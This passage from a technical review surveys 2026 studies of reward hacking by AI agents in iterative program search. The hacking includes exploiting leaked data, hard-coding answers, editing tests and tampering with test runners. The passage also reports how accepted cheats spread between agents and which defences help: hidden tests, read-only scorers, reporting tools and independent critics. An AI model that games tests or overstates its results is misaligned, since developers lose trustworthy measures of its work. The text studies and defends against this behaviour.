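An agent can also exploit the data without tampering with the scorer. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) presents three machine-learning tasks in which an agent repeatedly edits a program to improve a score, as in Karpathy's autoresearch. In the first, many rows of data come from the same source, such as one user or device. The agent can learn a general pattern or look up earlier values from the same source. Looking them up gives excellent visible results but fails on hidden data from new sources. The second task has near-copies of test rows in the training data, and the third has random labels that no legitimate method can predict.

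Across seven agents, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources, 72.5% on the task with near-copies and 16.3% on the task with random labels. Some of these classifications are debatable. Looking up a customer's earlier purchases is a normal way to predict the next one if the same customers will return, and half of the runs included no instruction to prepare for new sources.

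The other half had a rule that warned against this kind of overlap, so they provide clearer evidence. The rule lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points.

### How one accepted cheat leads to others

Many searches put earlier programs into the prompt for the next attempt, so a program that exploits the scoring can influence later ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one wrong expected output, so a correct program always failed one visible test. The instructions forbade special cases and changes to the tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

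Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The same thing can happen without teammates. When an accepted cheat appeared in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated. Evolutionary searches and chains of revisions create a similar situation, since each new program is modeled on an earlier one that scored well.

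Telling agents how the system accepted programs was enough to make some of them cheat. Of 68 agents working alone with an empty record, 30 cheated after reading that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working in teams with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 cheated. A developer may therefore want to describe the task to the agent but leave out the scoring rule.

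Rejecting a cheat afterwards helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they arrived before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these figures measure how cheating spreads more than how often it begins.

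Whether a hack spreads or dies out also depends on the difficulty of the task. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, model a chain in which each agent sees k earlier programs that passed the tests. Let x be the share of those programs that contain a hack. While x is small, the share in the next round is approximately

x_next = (kθ / u) × x

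Here θ is the chance that an agent produces a hack after seeing one hacked example, and u is its chance of solving the task after seeing none. The formula works because about kx of the agents see a hack, a fraction θ of those copy it, and honest solutions appear at a rate of u.

Suppose k is 5 and θ is 0.1. If the agent solves 80% of such tasks honestly, the multiplier is 0.63 and hacks die out. If it solves only 30%, the multiplier is 1.67 and they spread. The model assumes that each agent draws its examples at random. Many searches favour the highest-scoring ones, which could make hacks spread faster.

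Models again differed greatly. After seeing ten programs from a model that had learned to interfere with the test runner, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a hack 84.9% of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so less than 1% of the time.

### Asking the model to review its own search

If a model can recognise a hack, it could be used to check its own work. An appendix to *SpecBench* reports an earlier experiment that tried this on 43 GPU-kernel tasks from KernelBench and ten problems from ALE-Bench, which covers optimisation tasks such as scheduling and packing. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran 100-step searches. At some steps, the model read the history of programs, changes and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it found a problem, the system added a warning to later prompts.

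Zhao and colleagues counted a run as hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. The table shows the percentage of such runs.

| When the model reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, chosen at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, chosen at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, chosen at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
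| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

The reviews did not help reliably. Two of the four schedules lowered the rate on KernelBench by 17–19 points. But there is no clear reason why reviewing 15% of steps should work when reviewing 10% or 20% does not, so the 15% result may be chance. Reviewing after each improvement worked best on KernelBench but worst on ALE-Bench, where it raised the rate by about 21 points. The reviews also left the selection rule unchanged, so the search could still prefer an exploit that the model had identified.

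The KernelBench rates probably overstate hacking. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself, while the hidden score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. If a kernel takes 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, which timing noise could hide. A real speedup could therefore count as a hack.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues had agents write a short judgement of each experiment's validity as they logged it. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, 56.3% involved hacking when agents wrote these judgements and 55.6% when they did not. Lack of awareness was probably not the main problem, since six of the seven agents had noticed the shortcut in at least 88% of their hacking runs, according to the logs. Hu and colleagues had better results when the model checked each program just before submitting it and could replace it. This lowered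 the hacking rate for every model they tested, but most still submitted some hacks.

### Keeping some tests hidden from the agent

Unlike a self-review, a hidden test gives a result that is independent of the model that wrote the program. In *BAITBENCH*, the median drop in accuracy from the visible to the hidden data was 25 points for runs that the judges classified as hacking and 0.5 points for the others. The judges had seen the hidden results, so this comparison does not fully validate their decisions, but it shows how large the difference can be.

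A system can hold back some of the supplied tests and use them to choose among the finished candidates. In the compiler search, this would have favoured the real compiler, which scored 43%, over the table of answers, which scored 0%. The agent must not see the results of the held-back tests during the search. An unbiased final score requires a third set of tests that was not used to choose the candidate.

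A small set of hidden tests can miss a faulty program. If a program fails on 10% of the cases that matter, the chance that it passes n random hidden tests is 0.9^n, which is 35% for 10 tests and 4% for 30. The kind of test also matters. In one case, more than 900 tests of valid C programs did not reveal that a C compiler accepted invalid ones. Holding back tests that combine features is more useful than holding back a random share of similar tests.

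Hidden tests add less when the exploit is obvious in the code. *EvilGenie (2025)*, a benchmark of shorter programming problems, reports that a language-model judge detected clear cases very well and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This probably differs from the *SpecBench* result because an answer written into a short function is easier to spot than a missing connection between parts of a large system.

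### Protecting the scorer and reporting faulty tests

Read-only scoring stops an agent from changing the tests or the program that runs them. The evaluator should also compare outputs outside the process that runs the agent's code. Hu and colleagues used a separate evaluator of this kind to block the three known exploits in their study. But every agent in *BAITBENCH* had a read-only evaluator, and agents still hacked in more than half of the runs because the shortcuts were in the data.

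Giving agents a safe way to report a faulty test removes one reason to cheat. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine problems with known faults in their tests or checkers. Some agents had a tool for reporting faults, some had a written policy against hard-coding and editing tests, and some had both. Each row of the table combines 360 runs across the eight models.

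| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt against reward hacking | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely. The share of correct solutions hardly changed (52.5% with both measures, 50.6% with neither), so the agents were not simply giving up. The reports were also useful, since 99.4% of them identified a real fault.

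The written policy worked much better here than the rule in *BAITBENCH*. One likely reason is that the problems here had correct solutions and the fault was in the checking, so agents could follow the policy without accepting a poor result. In *BAITBENCH*, an honest agent had to accept a worse visible score.

Making test files read-only would complement the policy, which reduced hard-coding from 50 runs to 12 but changes to test files only from 35 to 23. With both tested measures in place, 15 of the remaining 19 cases involved changes to test files. If read-only files had prevented those 15 without pushing the agents towards other exploits, only 4 of the 360 runs would have involved hacking.

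### Using an independent critic

A separate model can catch exploits that the tests accept. When Hu and colleagues required a verifier's approval before delivering each program, the verifier blocked most hacks. Returning its objections to the agent also reduced the number of hacks in every combination they tested. But the strictest verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions.

The verifier should not see whether the program passed the visible tests, because this information made most of the verifiers accept more hacks. Test results similarly made the judge in the Verilog experiments overlook errors. A separate model may also avoid some of the blind spots that make self-critique unreliable.

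The system should probably remove a rejected program from the agent's history as well as from the list of candidates. In Vaid's experiments, agents continued to copy cheats that the reviewer had rejected, because the code stayed in their history. Vaid did not test whether removing it would help. The system could keep a copy for the developer and give the agent only a description of the original fault.

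### Stopping the search early

An agent that keeps revising a correct program risks breaking it. *Feedback Over Form (2026)* measured this with models of 1–3 billion parameters. When the system forced every program through three rounds of revision, 11 of the 12 rounds across four configurations broke more programs than they fixed. In one configuration, the third round broke 22 more than it fixed. Stopping early avoided this because the system left correct programs alone.

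The benefit is less certain for larger models. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and graded the patches at each stage. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after its tests first passed. With mini-SWE-agent, one of the two agent programs in the study, it then submitted the same patch in 80–87% of cases.

A rule that stops the agent once the same patch has passed its tests twice cut the cost by 23% on 386 new runs and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point. The experiment could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points, the limit set in advance.

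They break down the effect of stopping on the share of solved tasks as

change = −r × u × δ

where r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those whose patch would have changed later, and δ is how much more often the later patch is correct. Suppose the rule stops half of the runs and later changes raise the chance of success by 0.1. If 40% of the patches would have changed, stopping costs 2 points, and if 10% would have changed, it costs 0.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so δ was negative and stopping helped. A developer can measure r and u from ordinary logs, but needs hidden tests to measure δ.

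Revising until every visible test passes does not help when one of those tests is wrong. In *COBALT*'s altered problems, no correct program could pass every visible test, so an agent that continued until it passed could only stop with an incorrect program. All four models in the earlier table would have done better by submitting their first program. With reliable tests, revising helped one of the trained Qwen3 8B models, which improved from 46.6% to 56.9% over eight revisions. A limit on the number of revisions is therefore most useful when the tests may be wrong.
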